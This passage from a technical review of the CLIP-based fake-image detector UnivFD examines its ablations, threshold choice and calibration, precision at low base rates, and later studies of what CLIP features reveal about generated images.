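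Raising k from one neighbour to nine increased average recall from 70.30% to 75.95% but lowered accuracy on real images from 94.24% to 92.56%. The mAP barely changed, from 90.32% to 90.14%. Ojha and colleagues conclude that the method is not very sensitive to k, which is fair for the averages. The choice matters more on individual sets, with recall on DALL-E mini rising from 61.60% to 70.55%.

### What the method depends on

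The detector has few parts, and Ojha and colleagues varied most of them in turn. They present many of the results as charts, so the comparisons below often show which option did better without giving exact figures.

#### The encoder and its training data

Four frozen encoders were tested the same way, each with a linear probe trained on ProGAN images: CLIP's ViT-L/14, CLIP's ResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 that had both been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The CLIP encoders did better than the ImageNet ones, and ViT-L/14 did best. On t-SNE maps of the ProGAN training data, CLIP's ViT-L/14 separated real from generated images most clearly, followed by CLIP's ResNet-50. Neither ImageNet encoder separated them clearly.

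The two ResNet-50 encoders have nearly the same architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained. Ojha and colleagues offer two reasons for CLIP's lead. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of real images, and it had to match each image with a caption, which requires a fuller description than a one-word label does. The experiment can't separate these reasons because the ImageNet and CLIP encoders differ in both respects. The paper's introduction concludes that the encoder must have learned from internet-scale data. That is one reading of the result, but testing it would require an encoder trained on a huge collection without captions.

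#### LDM as the training source

In the main test, detectors are trained on images from a GAN and tested on images from diffusion models. To try the reverse, Ojha and colleagues trained the linear probe on 400,000 LAION photographs and 400,000 LDM images generated from the photographs' captions. The probe reached a mAP of 97.32% on GAN images, only two points below the 99.31% it reaches when trained on ProGAN, itself a GAN. A network trained end to end on the same LDM data reached 60.17%.

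The researchers also tested the nearest-neighbour method with both sources at once, putting ProGAN and LDM images in the fake bank and LSUN and LAION photographs in the real one. Its results were fairly even across generators, unlike those of the conventional classifier trained on the same mixture.

#### The amount and variety of training data

Ojha and colleagues trained the probe on sets of 8,000, 20,000, 80,000, 200,000 and 720,000 ProGAN images and photographs, and its results generally improved with more training data. The gains were smaller on other GANs than on diffusion models. Even for diffusion models, they found they could cut the training set to a third or a quarter with little loss in performance. This is unsurprising, since the probe has only 769 adjustable numbers and uses features the encoder had already learned.

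The variety of object categories in the training data mattered less than it had for the 2020 detector. Nearest neighbour performed decently on most generators even when its banks held images from only two categories. Wang and colleagues' 2020 detector had lost more than nine points of mAP when its training set was cut from 20 categories to two, though the cut also left fewer training images. An end-to-end network trained on two categories may pick up cues specific to them. CLIP's features were learned before the detector was trained and stay fixed, so training on few categories cannot make them more specific to those categories.

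#### The layer

UnivFD takes its features from the end of the encoder. In an appendix, Ojha and colleagues repeated the nearest-neighbour test with features from the 1st, 8th, 16th and 24th (final) layers. The first layer did badly, which they expected because comparing its features is almost like comparing pixels. The other three gave broadly similar results, so Ojha and colleagues concluded that the layer does not need to be chosen carefully.

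However, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that middle layers of the same CLIP encoder gave a higher AP than the last one. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a separate classifier on every third layer, using images from ADM (also called the Guided model). The best layer depended on the test images, and was the 12th for ADM and the 18th for BigGAN. The classifiers also tended to get different images wrong, which suggests that the layers hold different information. In *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (2025), t-SNE maps show real and generated images in tangled clusters at the first and last layers and in separable clusters in between.

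Park and colleagues suggest that the last layers mostly encode what a picture shows, while detection relies more on local detail. This fits with how CLIP is trained, since an image's final vector has to resemble the vector of its caption, and captions rarely mention texture. Their detector combines all the layers, with weights that depend on the image. Trained on ADM and tested on eight generators, it averaged 88.2% accuracy against UnivFD's 82.3%. On eight older test sets, seven of them from GANs, its lead was smaller, 91.4% against 89.1%, and on DeepFake it scored 58.7% against UnivFD's 80.2%.

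The two experiments on layer choice contradict each other less than they appear to. The 2023 experiment tested only four layers, using nearest neighbour and ProGAN training data. It showed that the method still works when the layer changes, but it was too coarse to find the best layer. UnivFD therefore probably leaves some of CLIP's useful information unused.

#### Blur and compression

Ojha and colleagues also tested UnivFD's linear probe on images blurred or JPEG-compressed with increasing strength. Both the probe and the 2020 detector were fairly robust. The 2020 detector's results varied less as the damage grew, probably because its whole network had been trained on blurred and compressed images, whereas only UnivFD's last layer had. The probe still had a much higher AP on diffusion and autoregressive images.

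Ojha and colleagues argue that the extreme settings matter less because a strongly blurred picture is of little use to a forger. At a blur strength (sigma) of 2, the loss of quality is obvious. The argument works for deliberate evasion by blurring, but it covers less of what happens to pictures online, which may be resized, cropped and compressed several times and still look fine.

### What GAN and diffusion images have in common

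The detector transfers from ProGAN to diffusion models and from LDM to GANs, which implies that images from both families share something that CLIP's features capture. Ojha and colleagues call this a "hidden link" and do not identify it. Their spectra had suggested that GANs and diffusion models leave different frequency patterns, so a shared grid is not an obvious explanation.

The researchers compared the LDM images whose CLIP vectors lay closest to those of ProGAN's generated images with the LDM images whose vectors lay farthest away. The closest ones looked less realistic, so visible flaws such as odd shapes or smeared detail may be part of the link between the two generators' images. If so, images from better generators would be harder for UnivFD to detect, although a few sample pictures are weak evidence for that.

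Another possibility is that the probe detects compression. The photographs in both training sets were already compressed when collected, but the generated images may not have been. A probe could learn this difference from either set and apply it to the other, although the random JPEG compression during training should weaken the cue. The 2023 experiments do not rule this out, and later studies have examined both the CLIP features and the file formats more closely.

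## Choosing the threshold between real and generated

UnivFD's linear probe has a mean AP of 93.38% on the 2023 test sets, but its accuracy is 81.38%. Part of the gap arises because Ojha and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for every generator, which was a poor choice for several of the test sets.

### The 2023 procedure

An appendix to the 2023 paper describes how its researchers looked for a threshold for the older detectors:

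1. Take ProGAN images and photographs held back from training, run them through the detector and record every score.
2. Use one of these scores as the threshold and count how many of the images the detector classifies correctly.
3. Repeat this for each of the other scores.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

The search only needs to try the recorded scores as thresholds, because accuracy changes only when the threshold passes an image's score.

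Almost any threshold between a little above 0 and a little below 1 classified the held-out images nearly perfectly, so Ojha and colleagues took the middle of the range, about 0.5. The instructions that the Wisconsin AI and Vision Lab released with the code give the same threshold for calculating UnivFD's own accuracy.

If accuracy barely changes as the threshold moves from 0.2 to 0.8, hardly any of the held-out images score in that range. They therefore can't be used to choose between 0.2 and 0.8 for another generator, whose images may well score there. The threshold of 0.5 is a convention that happens to work for ProGAN.

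#### The search in the released code

The released code searches for the threshold with the function `find_best_threshold`. The function first checks whether every real image scores no higher than every generated one. If so, the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and the function returns the midpoint between the highest real score and the lowest generated score.

If the groups overlap, the function tries every score in turn. In the earlier six-image example with photograph D at 0.35, the generated images A, B and C score 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, and the other photographs, E and F, score 0.05 and 0.02. The search then runs as follows:

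| Threshold tried | Images called fake | Correct verdicts out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | A | 4 |
| 0.35 | A, D | 3 |
| 0.30 | A, B, D | 4 |
| 0.20 | A, B, C, D | 5 |
| 0.05 | A, B, C, D, E | 4 |
| 0.02 | all six | 3 |

The function returns 0.20. When two thresholds tie, it keeps the one that comes later in the list of images.

The code treats ties inconsistently. During the search, an image that scores exactly the threshold counts as fake, but the function that calculates the final accuracy counts it as real. In the example, image C scores exactly 0.20, so it becomes "real" and the number of correct verdicts drops from five to four. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, one verdict changes accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points, so this has no practical effect on large test sets.

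### The oracle threshold

Ojha and colleagues found an oracle threshold for the version of the 2020 detector with 50% augmentation by running the same search on each test set instead of on the held-out ProGAN images. The detector's average accuracy rose from 64.73% to 76.26%.

Accuracy rose from 69.24% to 93.11% on StyleGAN and from 58.98% to 82.40% on BigGAN. The average over all six GANs rose from 78.2% to 91.2%, so much of the apparent failure to recognise other GANs was due to a badly placed threshold. The average over the eight diffusion and autoregressive sets rose by nearly as much, from 52.9% to 64.2%, but this is still poor.

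For LDM with 200 steps, the oracle's lower threshold raised the share of generated images detected from 3.05% to 74.6%, but reduced the share of photographs classified correctly from 99.61% to 51.71%. The detector, which had labelled almost every image real, now labelled nearly half of the photographs fake.

Oracle accuracy is also slightly too high, because it is measured on the same images used to choose the threshold. This matters for small sets such as SAN, where even random scores would give an oracle accuracy of about 53% on average. The 2020 detector's oracle accuracy of 57.04% on SAN is therefore hardly better than chance.

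Ojha and colleagues did not report an oracle accuracy for UnivFD, so their comparison favours the 2020 detector. Even so, UnivFD's nearest-neighbour version, which had no access to test labels, reached 84.25%, against 76.26% for the oracle version of the 2020 detector. They conclude that the older detector's threshold is not its only problem, and its results on LDM support this. The released evaluation script calculates the best threshold and the resulting accuracy for UnivFD on every test set, but it saves only the AP and the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

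### High AP with low accuracy

The published AP figures still reveal something about what an oracle would have given UnivFD. Let D be the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate that any threshold achieves. The best possible balanced accuracy is then (1 + D)/2. On a set with equal numbers of real and generated images, D also limits the AP:

AP ≤ (1 + D)/2 + (D/4) · ln((2 − D)/D)

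The limit follows from the definition of AP. A threshold low enough to catch a share r of the generated images also wrongly flags at least a share r − D of the real ones, so the precision is at most r/(2r − D), or 1 if r is below D. Averaging over all values of r gives the formula. Conversely, a reported AP sets a minimum for D and so for the accuracy at the best threshold. The last column of the table gives this minimum for UnivFD's linear probe.

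| Test set | AP | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRN | 96.72% | 59.50% | at least 87% |
| IMLE | 99.00% | 72.00% | at least 93% |
| SAN | 79.02% | 57.50% | at least 66% |
| LDM, 200 steps with guidance | 92.15% | 73.76% | at least 79% |
| Guided | 87.77% | 70.03% | at least 74% |
| DALL-E mini | 97.15% | 86.78% | at least 88% |

The threshold that suits ProGAN is wrong for CRN and IMLE. A better one would raise accuracy by at least 27 points on CRN and 21 on IMLE. For Guided, the guaranteed gain is only four points, and the lower AP suggests that the detector is also worse at ranking generated images above real ones.

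The paper doesn't split the probe's accuracy into real and generated images, but the published figures show which way the threshold is off. The CRN and IMLE test sets use the same game frames as their real images, so the probe has the same false-positive rate, f, on both. Its 59.5% accuracy on CRN means that its recall there is f + 19 points, and its 72% accuracy on IMLE means that its recall there is f + 44 points. Recall can't exceed 100%, so f is at most 56%.

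The AP of 96.72% on CRN gives a much tighter bound on f, the fraction of game frames that the probe flags as fake. Every CRN image that scores below the threshold also scores below all the flagged game frames, so the precision at such an image is at most 1/(1 + f). The AP can therefore be this high only if f is below about 5%. This means the probe classifies nearly all the game frames as real and detects only 19% to 24% of the CRN images. Most CRN images score below 0.5 but above most of the game frames, so the threshold is too high.

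This assumes that the AP and the accuracy come from the same images. The percentages are also rough, because the test sets may be small. All but one of the probe's accuracies on the eleven older sets are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if each set had only 100 real and 100 generated images.

### Calibrating on a few images

Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, tried to correct the threshold without retraining the detectors. They found that nine existing detectors, including UnivFD, tended to classify images from unseen generators as real, even when the test set had equal numbers of real and generated images. To correct this, they adjust the detector's output by a single number, which they estimate from a few images of the kind the detector has to judge.

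The adjustment applies to the logit, the input to the sigmoid. For UnivFD's linear probe, the logit is w · φ(x) + b. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and negative logits give lower scores.

#### Their explanation of the shift

Yang and colleagues start from what a perfectly trained detector would output. By Bayes' theorem, its logit is

f(x) = log [p_train(x | fake) / p_train(x | real)] + log [P_train(fake) / P_train(real)]

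The first term compares how likely image x is among the generated and the real images in the training data. The second depends on how many of each there were, and is zero if the numbers were equal. At test time, the generated images come from a different generator and may make up a different share of the total. Yang and colleagues assume that the real images stay the same. The best rule is then to call an image fake if f(x) + Δ(x) is above 0, where

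Δ(x) = log [p_test(x | fake) / p_train(x | fake)] + log [odds_test / odds_train]

The odds are the ratio of generated to real images. The second term is the same for every image. The first term generally varies, but Yang and colleagues assume it is roughly a constant, c, for all the generated test images, because images from one generator tend to differ from the training images in a consistent way. Under this assumption, Δ is a single number, and adding it to every logit gives the best decision.

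The constant-shift assumption probably doesn't hold exactly. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so if the ratio were constant over all the new generator's images, those images would have to be a subset of what the training generator makes. But a new generator is a problem because its images are unlike ProGAN's. A trained network's logit also need not follow Bayes' formula on unfamiliar images. The derivation is a reasonable motivation for trying a single number, but whether that works has to be tested in experiments.

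The assumption that real images stay the same is also doubtful for UnivFD. In the 2023 test, its nearest-neighbour version with k = 9 misclassified as fake 0.4% of the real images in the StyleGAN test set, 12.8% in CycleGAN's and 39% in SITD's. False alarms were rare for photographs like those in the training set and more common for some others.

#### With and without labels

The supervised version needs a few images labelled as real or generated. It replaces each logit with a small bell curve and adds up the curves for each class, which gives one smooth distribution for real images and one for generated images. This method is called kernel density estimation. The program then looks for the threshold α that minimises the share of the real distribution above α plus the share of the generated distribution below it. With 100 images, this takes less than a thousandth of a second on an ordinary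 processor.

The smoothing should help most when there are few images, because simple counting then often leaves many thresholds tied. With the 2020 detector, the supervised version did well with only four images. It also beat binary search and gradient training of the offset. The binary search was a weak baseline, since it starts by comparing the lowest and highest logits as thresholds, and both give about 50% accuracy. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with the exhaustive search in the 2023 code.

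The unsupervised version works without labels. It looks for the point around which the distribution of all the logits balances:

∫ (z − α) p(z) dz = 0

Here z is a logit and p(z) is the smoothed distribution. The solution is the mean, so the method uses the sample's average logit as the threshold. If half of the sample is generated, this threshold lies midway between the average logit of the photographs and that of the generated images, which is sensible when both groups have a similar spread.

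Setting the threshold at the sample's mean logit requires a balanced sample. Suppose that photographs have an average logit of −6 and generated images −2. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is −4, which lies between the groups. If only 1 image in 100 is generated, the threshold is −5.96, close to the average for photographs, and the detector would flag nearly half of the photographs as fake. Yang and colleagues drew their samples at random from benchmark sets with equal or similar numbers of photographs and generated images, so their tests don't show this weakness.

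#### Results

The calibration sample has 100 images by default, but both versions still worked well with 10. Each result is an average over ten random samples. The table shows how calibration changed UnivFD's results. For the test on AIGCDetectBenchmark, which has 16 generators, the detector was trained on ProGAN images. For the tests on GenImage and on Chameleon, a set of generated images that people had mistaken for photographs, it was trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

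| Test set | Default threshold | Calibrated with labels | Calibrated without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGCDetectBenchmark, mean | 78.43% | 86.35% | 86.20% |
| – CycleGAN | 98.33% | 98.33% | 98.30% |
| – StyleGAN2 | 74.96% | 92.60% | 92.22% |
| – Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 63.66% | 79.83% | 79.59% |
| – Midjourney | 56.13% | 68.66% | 68.77% |
| – DALL-E 2 | 50.75% | 63.00% | 62.80% |
| GenImage, mean | 77.05% | 82.37% | 82.14% |
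| – BigGAN | 61.40% | 79.05% | 78.97% |
| – ADM | 53.86% | 57.67% | 56.62% |
| Chameleon | 59.11% | 67.28% | 67.44% |

A better threshold adds about eight points on the first benchmark and five on the second, and using labels to choose it makes almost no difference for UnivFD. The gains range from nothing on CycleGAN, where the default threshold already suits the images, to almost 18 points on StyleGAN2. Calibration also helps after JPEG compression at quality 90, where supervised calibration raises UnivFD's average on AIGCDetectBenchmark from 71.65% to 80.78%.

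Calibrating the threshold also improved other detectors. RINE, which uses features from CLIP's intermediate layers, rose from 86.77% to 94.56% on AIGCDetectBenchmark, the best result in the comparison and slightly ahead of calibrated AIDE (94.42%). UnivFD's calibrated 86.35% is still below the 92.80% that AIDE reaches with its default threshold, so the threshold explains only part of the gap between UnivFD and newer methods.

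Calibration did not raise the frequency-based detector FreDect above chance on DALL-E 2. Its original accuracy was 34.70%, worse than guessing, because it often scored real images as more likely to be generated than the generated ones. Supervised calibration raised accuracy to 49.75%, about what a detector would get by giving every image the same label, and unsupervised calibration left it almost unchanged at 34.65%.

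Yang and colleagues took the 100 calibration images from the test data, so a detector about to judge Midjourney images had already been calibrated on a sample of Midjourney images and matching photographs. Someone checking a single picture of unknown origin does not have this advantage, so the method better suits a large batch of images from one source.

### Why calibration cannot change AP

Adding a constant to every logit has exactly the same effect as moving the threshold. If the constant is a, the detector calls an image fake when

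σ(f(x) + a) > 0.5

The sigmoid is above 0.5 exactly when its input is above 0, so σ(f(x) + a) > 0.5 is the same condition as f(x) > −a. Applying the sigmoid to both sides gives σ(f(x)) > σ(−a), so the threshold on the original score moves from 0.5 to σ(−a). For UnivFD's linear probe, the calibration changes the constant b and leaves the weights alone.

For example, adding 1.73 to the logits is the same as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15. A generated image's score rises from 0.20 to 0.59 and a photograph's from 0.10 to 0.39, so a threshold of 0.5 now separates them.

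Adding the same constant to every image's logit doesn't change the order of the images. AP and AUROC depend only on this order, so they stay the same within a test set. Combining several test sets after adding a different constant to each could change them, because logits from different sets would shift by different amounts.

Calibration can therefore close the gap between AP and accuracy on a set like CRN, where the scores already separate real from generated images well. On Chameleon, the scores of real and generated images overlap heavily for all nine detectors, and Yang and colleagues conclude that moving the threshold may not be enough in such cases.

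### One threshold for all image sources

Two years before this calibration method, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues tried to build a detector that would not need a new threshold for each source (*Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, 2024). Their detector, ZED, learns only from real images. Its neural network, built for lossless compression, predicts each pixel's value from a smaller version of the image and some neighbouring pixels.

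A compression program uses few bits for pixels it predicts well and many for pixels it predicts poorly. For each pixel, ZED calculates the actual number of bits needed and the number expected from its network's predictions. If the image resembles the photographs in the training set, the two should agree on average, even for a complicated scene that takes many bits to store. Generated images have somewhat different statistics, so the two numbers tend to differ. ZED's best-performing score is the absolute difference between this gap in the full-size image and the gap in the half-size image.

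Cozzolino and colleagues tested ZED and ten other detectors, including UnivFD, on 30 sets of images from generators such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v5. ZED averaged an AUROC of 90.0% and UnivFD averaged 88.4%, so the two ranked images about equally well overall.

The paper also plots balanced accuracy against the threshold for each detector. Each plot has one curve for each of six collections of real images, including LSUN, COCO and RAISE, averaged over the generators tested with that collection. ZED's curves all peak at nearly the same threshold, so one value gives close to the best accuracy on every collection. For UnivFD and the other detectors, the best threshold varies between collections, so any single threshold gives accuracy well below the best on some of them.

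Cozzolino and colleagues use these plots to argue for ZED. Their case is reasonable, because AUROC doesn't reflect this difference at all, and a detector with a stable threshold is much easier to use on images of unknown origin. But the single best threshold marked on each plot is chosen from the test data, so it is also an oracle threshold, though one shared between the collections. The photographs and the generators both change from one curve to the next, so the plots can't show which change shifts UnivFD's best threshold.

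ZED's stability also depends on photographs resembling its training images. Cozzolino and colleagues warn that its statistics may be unreliable for images that are heavily compressed or resized, as many are on the web. Its main score was also weak on some test sets. On Glide images paired with RAISE photographs, it had an AUROC of 65.1%, compared with 72.8% for UnivFD.

### When few images are generated

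Both the 2023 search and the calibration method look for the threshold that works best when half of the images are generated, but few collections outside the benchmarks are split that evenly.

The averages for UnivFD's nearest-neighbour version with k = 9 show how much this matters. It classified 92.56% of real images and 75.95% of generated images correctly. Suppose that it checks 10,000 images, of which 1 in 100 is generated:

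- Of the 100 generated images, it flags about 76 and misses 24.
- Of the 9,900 real images, it wrongly flags 7.44%, which is about 737.

It flags about 813 images in total, and only 76 of them are generated. The chance that a flagged image really is generated is about 9%. In general, if a share π of the images is generated,

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false-positive rate)

| Share of images that are generated | Share of flagged images that are generated |
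|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

The first row shows the mix of images used in the benchmarks. The detector is the same in all four rows, and only the mix changes.

An image that the detector flags is still about nine times as likely to be generated as one picked at random from the collection, while an image it does not flag has only about a 0.26% chance of being generated. The detector could therefore be useful as a first filter before a closer check, provided that someone has time to look at ten or eleven flagged images for each generated one they find. Treating a flag as proof would mean wrongly accusing far too many people of passing off generated pictures as photographs. The detector would classify 92.4% of the images correctly, whereas a program that called every image real would classify 99% correctly.

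In theory, the second term of Yang and colleagues' formula for Δ(x) corrects for a change in the proportion of generated images. If the training set was balanced and 1 image in 100 is now generated, the odds fall from 1 to 1/99, and the term is log(1/99), or about −4.6. A detector whose scores were true probabilities should then call an image fake only if its score is above 0.99. This correction raises the threshold, while the correction for an unseen generator usually lowers it. In practice, neither version of the calibration method corrects for the proportion of generated images, because the supervised one gives both kinds of error equal weight and the unsupervised one relies on a balanced sample.

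The threshold can also be set without images from the unknown generator, by choosing an acceptable false-positive rate and using only photographs. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of the photographs exceed. If only 1 image in 100 is generated, though, about half of the images flagged at this threshold would be real photographs, even if the detector caught every generated one. The method also needs many photographs, since in a sample of 100 the 1% threshold depends on a single picture. The photographs need to resemble those the detector will be used on, because UnivFD's false-positive rate varies so much between collections.

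## What CLIP features reveal about a generated image

UnivFD's results depend on what the linear probe detects in CLIP's features, whatever the threshold. Ojha and colleagues expected fine detail to matter most, but they did not test this.

Many later researchers take the opposite view. In *CO-SPY*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) classify UnivFD as a "semantic" detector, meaning one that judges an image by its content, such as the number of fingers on a hand. In their tests, JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of UnivFD and another semantic detector by about 2 points, while two detectors that look for pixel-level traces lost about 17. This shows that the evidence UnivFD uses mostly survives compression, but that evidence need not be content, since lighting, contrast and moderate blur survive compression too.

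### Removing and adding low-level traces

Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), who later built ZED, ran a more direct test in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*. They gave the captions of real photographs to a text-to-image generator and paired each photograph with the image generated from its caption. The two images in a pair show similar things, so a classifier could not separate them by subject. The researchers ran both images through CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, took the features from its next-to-last layer, and trained a support vector machine on them. Like a linear probe, this classifier computes a weighted sum of the features.

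The main version used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and images from LDM. With only ten pairs, its AUROC was above 85% for both GANs and diffusion models. More pairs added 5 to 10 points, until the gains levelled off at about 10,000 pairs. A useful detector therefore needs very few examples, which suggests that CLIP's features already separate many generated images from photographs.

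Cozzolino and colleagues then tested 18 generators. With 10,000 pairs, their detector averaged an AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 84.1% for UnivFD. On four commercial generators (DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, Midjourney v5 and Adobe Firefly), it averaged 80.5%, or 87.0% when its training images included resized and compressed copies, compared with 73.8% for UnivFD. At a threshold of 0.5, the version trained without altered copies had an accuracy of only 52.6% on commercial images, so it had the same threshold problem as UnivFD.

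To find out whether the detector relied on low-level traces, the researchers removed them from generated images and added them to photographs. In the first test, they shrank Stable Diffusion images by a factor of four, which erased the peaks that upsampling leaves in the frequency spectrum. In the second, they passed photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which left them looking the same but added peaks like those of generated images. The table gives the AUROC for SDXL and includes a detector that depends on low-level traces, the ResNet-50 that Corvi and colleagues trained on LDM images.

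| Detector | Original images | Traces removed from generated images | Traces added to photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues' ResNet-50 | 100% | 45.6% | 67.6% |
| CLIP, 10,000 pairs | 87.4% | 80.5% | 80.6% |
| CLIP, 10,000 pairs, with resized and compressed copies | 90.1% | 91.6% | 84.0% |

The ResNet-50 fell below chance when the peaks disappeared, while the CLIP detectors lost at most seven points. The CLIP detectors therefore can't rely mainly on the peaks.

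Some of this robustness comes from the detector resizing each image to the encoder's input size, 224 pixels. A 1,024-pixel SDXL image loses most of its finest detail in that step, whether or not it was shrunk beforehand. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 are better evidence, because their images were at most 768 pixels wide and shrinking left them smaller than the encoder's input. The CLIP detector trained with altered copies still had AUROCs of 95.9% and 92.6% on them. However, the researchers shrank only the generated images, which may have made them blurrier than the photographs and so easier to detect.

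UnivFD, which crops images instead of resizing them, was much less robust. Compression lowered its AUROC by up to 10 points, and it became useless when Cozzolino and colleagues reduced images to 25% of their size. The two detectors use nearly the same features from the same encoder, but UnivFD's encoder receives the original pixels. UnivFD therefore seems to depend on fine detail to some extent, as Ojha and colleagues expected.

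Cozzolino and colleagues conclude that CLIP features are "largely independent of low-level forensic traces". Their best support for this is that the scores of the CLIP detector and the ResNet-50 were almost uncorrelated on 4,800 images. Detectors that respond to different evidence should make different mistakes, so combining them should help. When the researchers classified an image as real only if both detectors did, average accuracy across the three groups of generators (GANs, diffusion models and commercial tools) rose from 73.1% for the CLIP detector alone to 80.5%, and average AUROC rose from 89.4% to 93.0%.

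### Turning the probe's features into words

If CLIP detectors don't depend mainly on low-level traces, they might respond to something that words can describe. In *C2P-CLIP*, Tan, Tao and colleagues (2025) investigated this by translating the features into English with ClipCap, a program that writes a caption from a CLIP image vector. For a picture of a cat, ClipCap produced "A cat laying on top of a wooden table."

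They then gave ClipCap a version of the vector that reflects the weights of UnivFD's linear probe:

d(x) = w ∘ φ(x) + b

Here ∘ multiplies each feature by its own weight, so features with large weights stand out in d(x). For the same cat, the caption became "A picture of a street with a lot of different things." It no longer mentions the cat, and neither this caption nor the others that Tan and colleagues show mentions whether the image is real or fake.

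Tan and colleagues then counted words in the captions of many such vectors. Some words were more frequent for real images and others for generated ones, and a few of these differences appeared with both ProGAN and StyleGAN, a generator not used in training. For example, the frequency of "women" differed between real and generated images in both the ProGAN data and StyleGAN's cat pictures. They infer that the probe works by matching similar concepts across generators and has no general concept of a fake image.

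The evidence for this is weak. ClipCap was trained to caption ordinary CLIP vectors, and multiplying each feature by a weight produces a vector unlike any of them. ClipCap still writes a fluent sentence, but the wording may depend more on ClipCap's own tendencies than on the probe. The appearance of a word like "women" in captions for pictures of cats suggests this. Repeating the procedure with random weights would show whether similar captions appear, but the paper doesn't report such a test. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they counted single words and did not analyse whole captions.

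C2P-CLIP, a detector built on this idea, outperforms UnivFD on UnivFD's own benchmark. Its training adds the word "Camera" to the caption of every photograph and "Deepfake" to the caption of every ProGAN image. Small trainable layers inside the otherwise frozen image encoder then learn to match images with these captions, while a linear classifier learns to separate the two classes.

When Tan and colleagues replaced the two words with "Biden" for photographs and "Trump" for generated images, accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 93.0%. Those names have nothing to do with how an image was made, so the meaning of the words can't account for much of the gain. The words probably help mainly by giving the encoder a fixed target for each class. Most of the improvement came from the small trainable layers, which alone raised accuracy from 79.7% to 88.6%. Matching images with plain captions added 1.1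 points, and the two words added another 4.1.

### Photographic cues in matched pairs

A third study, *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026), measured how the probe's scores relate to a fixed list of descriptions. The researchers built a dataset, SynthCLIC, from photographs collected for an image compression competition, some taken by professionals and some with mobile phones. Google's Gemini model described each photograph, and four generators turned each description into an image: Imagen 3, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and two versions of FLUX. The test set has 428 photographs and 1,712 generated counterparts. Each photograph is in the same split as its counterparts, so a detector isn't tested on scenes from its training data.

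The researchers trained a linear probe on frozen CLIP features and then compared its scores with 168 cues. Each cue is a pair of opposite descriptions, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". CLIP's text encoder turns both into vectors, t⁺ and t⁻, and the difference between them gives a direction:

v = (t⁺ − t⁻) / |t⁺ − t⁻|

An image's score on the cue is e · v, where e is its CLIP vector scaled to length 1. The score increases as the image matches the first description more closely relative to the second.

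Willi and colleagues calculated the correlation between each cue and the probe's score separately for photographs and generated images, then averaged the two, because any cue that differs between the classes would otherwise appear related to the score. Higher scores, which indicate that an image is more likely to be generated, tended to go with clean framing (a correlation of 0.33), clean rendering of low light (0.31) and high clarity (0.26). Lower scores went with the texture of instant film (0.30), a documentary look (0.22) and legible text (0.20). These correlations are moderate, and the typical cue's was about 0.12, so no single cue comes close to explaining the score.

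Compared with the photographs they were based on, the generated images moved towards clean framing and clean low light, and away from the documentary look and instant film. The largest change was towards the streaked background that a photographer gets by following a moving subject with the camera. Generated images thus tend to look more polished and more deliberately composed. The subject of the picture can explain little of this difference because the two images in each pair share a description, although a description does not specify every detail.

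A classifier that used only the 168 cue scores had an AUROC of 83.4%, compared with 92.1% for the full probe. The cues therefore cover much of the information the probe could use, but this doesn't show that the probe uses them, because 168 arbitrary directions might also retain a good part of the information in 768 features. A stronger test would change one property of a picture, for instance by adding film grain, and measure whether the score falls.

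SynthCLIC's images also contain low-level traces. A conventional network trained in the same way as the 2020 detector, but on SynthCLIC, reached 98% mAP on the test set, while the CLIP probe reached 92%. The probe relies more on photographic cues because of CLIP's features, not because new generators have stopped leaving traces.

### Between fine detail and subject

Other work suggests that CLIP detectors use something between pixel-level traces and the subject of an image. *NS-Net* (2025) compares photographs from LSUN with SDXL images in two sets of 2,000. Frozen CLIP features separated the two classes well when the generated images differed in content from the photographs, but poorly when the content matched closely. Removing the part of each vector that represents content produced a clear separation. This suggests that content can hide the difference between real and generated images,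 so a probe trained on mismatched images may learn the subjects instead. The probe in Willi and colleagues' study did well on matched pairs, probably because training on labelled pairs let it ignore the directions that represent content.

*When Semantics Regulate* (2025) fine-tuned selected layers of a CLIP encoder, with and without cutting the training images into squares and shuffling the squares. Without shuffling, the encoder tended to memorise the overall layout and content of its training images and transferred poorly to other generators. Shuffling reduced this and most helped the deeper layers, which carry more of the image's meaning.

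Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, degraded paintings by people and by generators step by step to find the size of the detail that distinguishes them. Even without labels, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, largely separated the two groups. The separation mostly survived converting the images to greyscale, and it survived shrinking them to 112 pixels and enlarging them again to the encoder's input size of 336. At 24 pixels, the groups largely overlapped.

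Asperti also trained a classifier on random crops. Accuracy was 51.6%, close to chance, when the crop's sides were 10% as long as the shorter side of the painting. It rose to 76.3% at 20% and 94.3% at 40%. The classifier needed a fairly large piece of the picture, but not the whole composition, since the crops cut most of it away. It also did not need the finest texture, since shrinking removes that.

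Asperti tried to rule out differences in file format by saving the images again as PNG files, and found that the CLIP vectors did not change. But PNG preserves every pixel, including any damage from earlier JPEG compression, so this test could not have revealed the effect of that damage. Asperti also found that tiny, almost invisible changes to a painting, of at most 5% of the brightness range, could move its vector a long way along the separating direction. This shows that a small change in the pixels can affect the vector as a large change in the kind of picture would. It doesn't prove that CLIP normally relies on invisible detail, because such changes can cause errors in most image networks.

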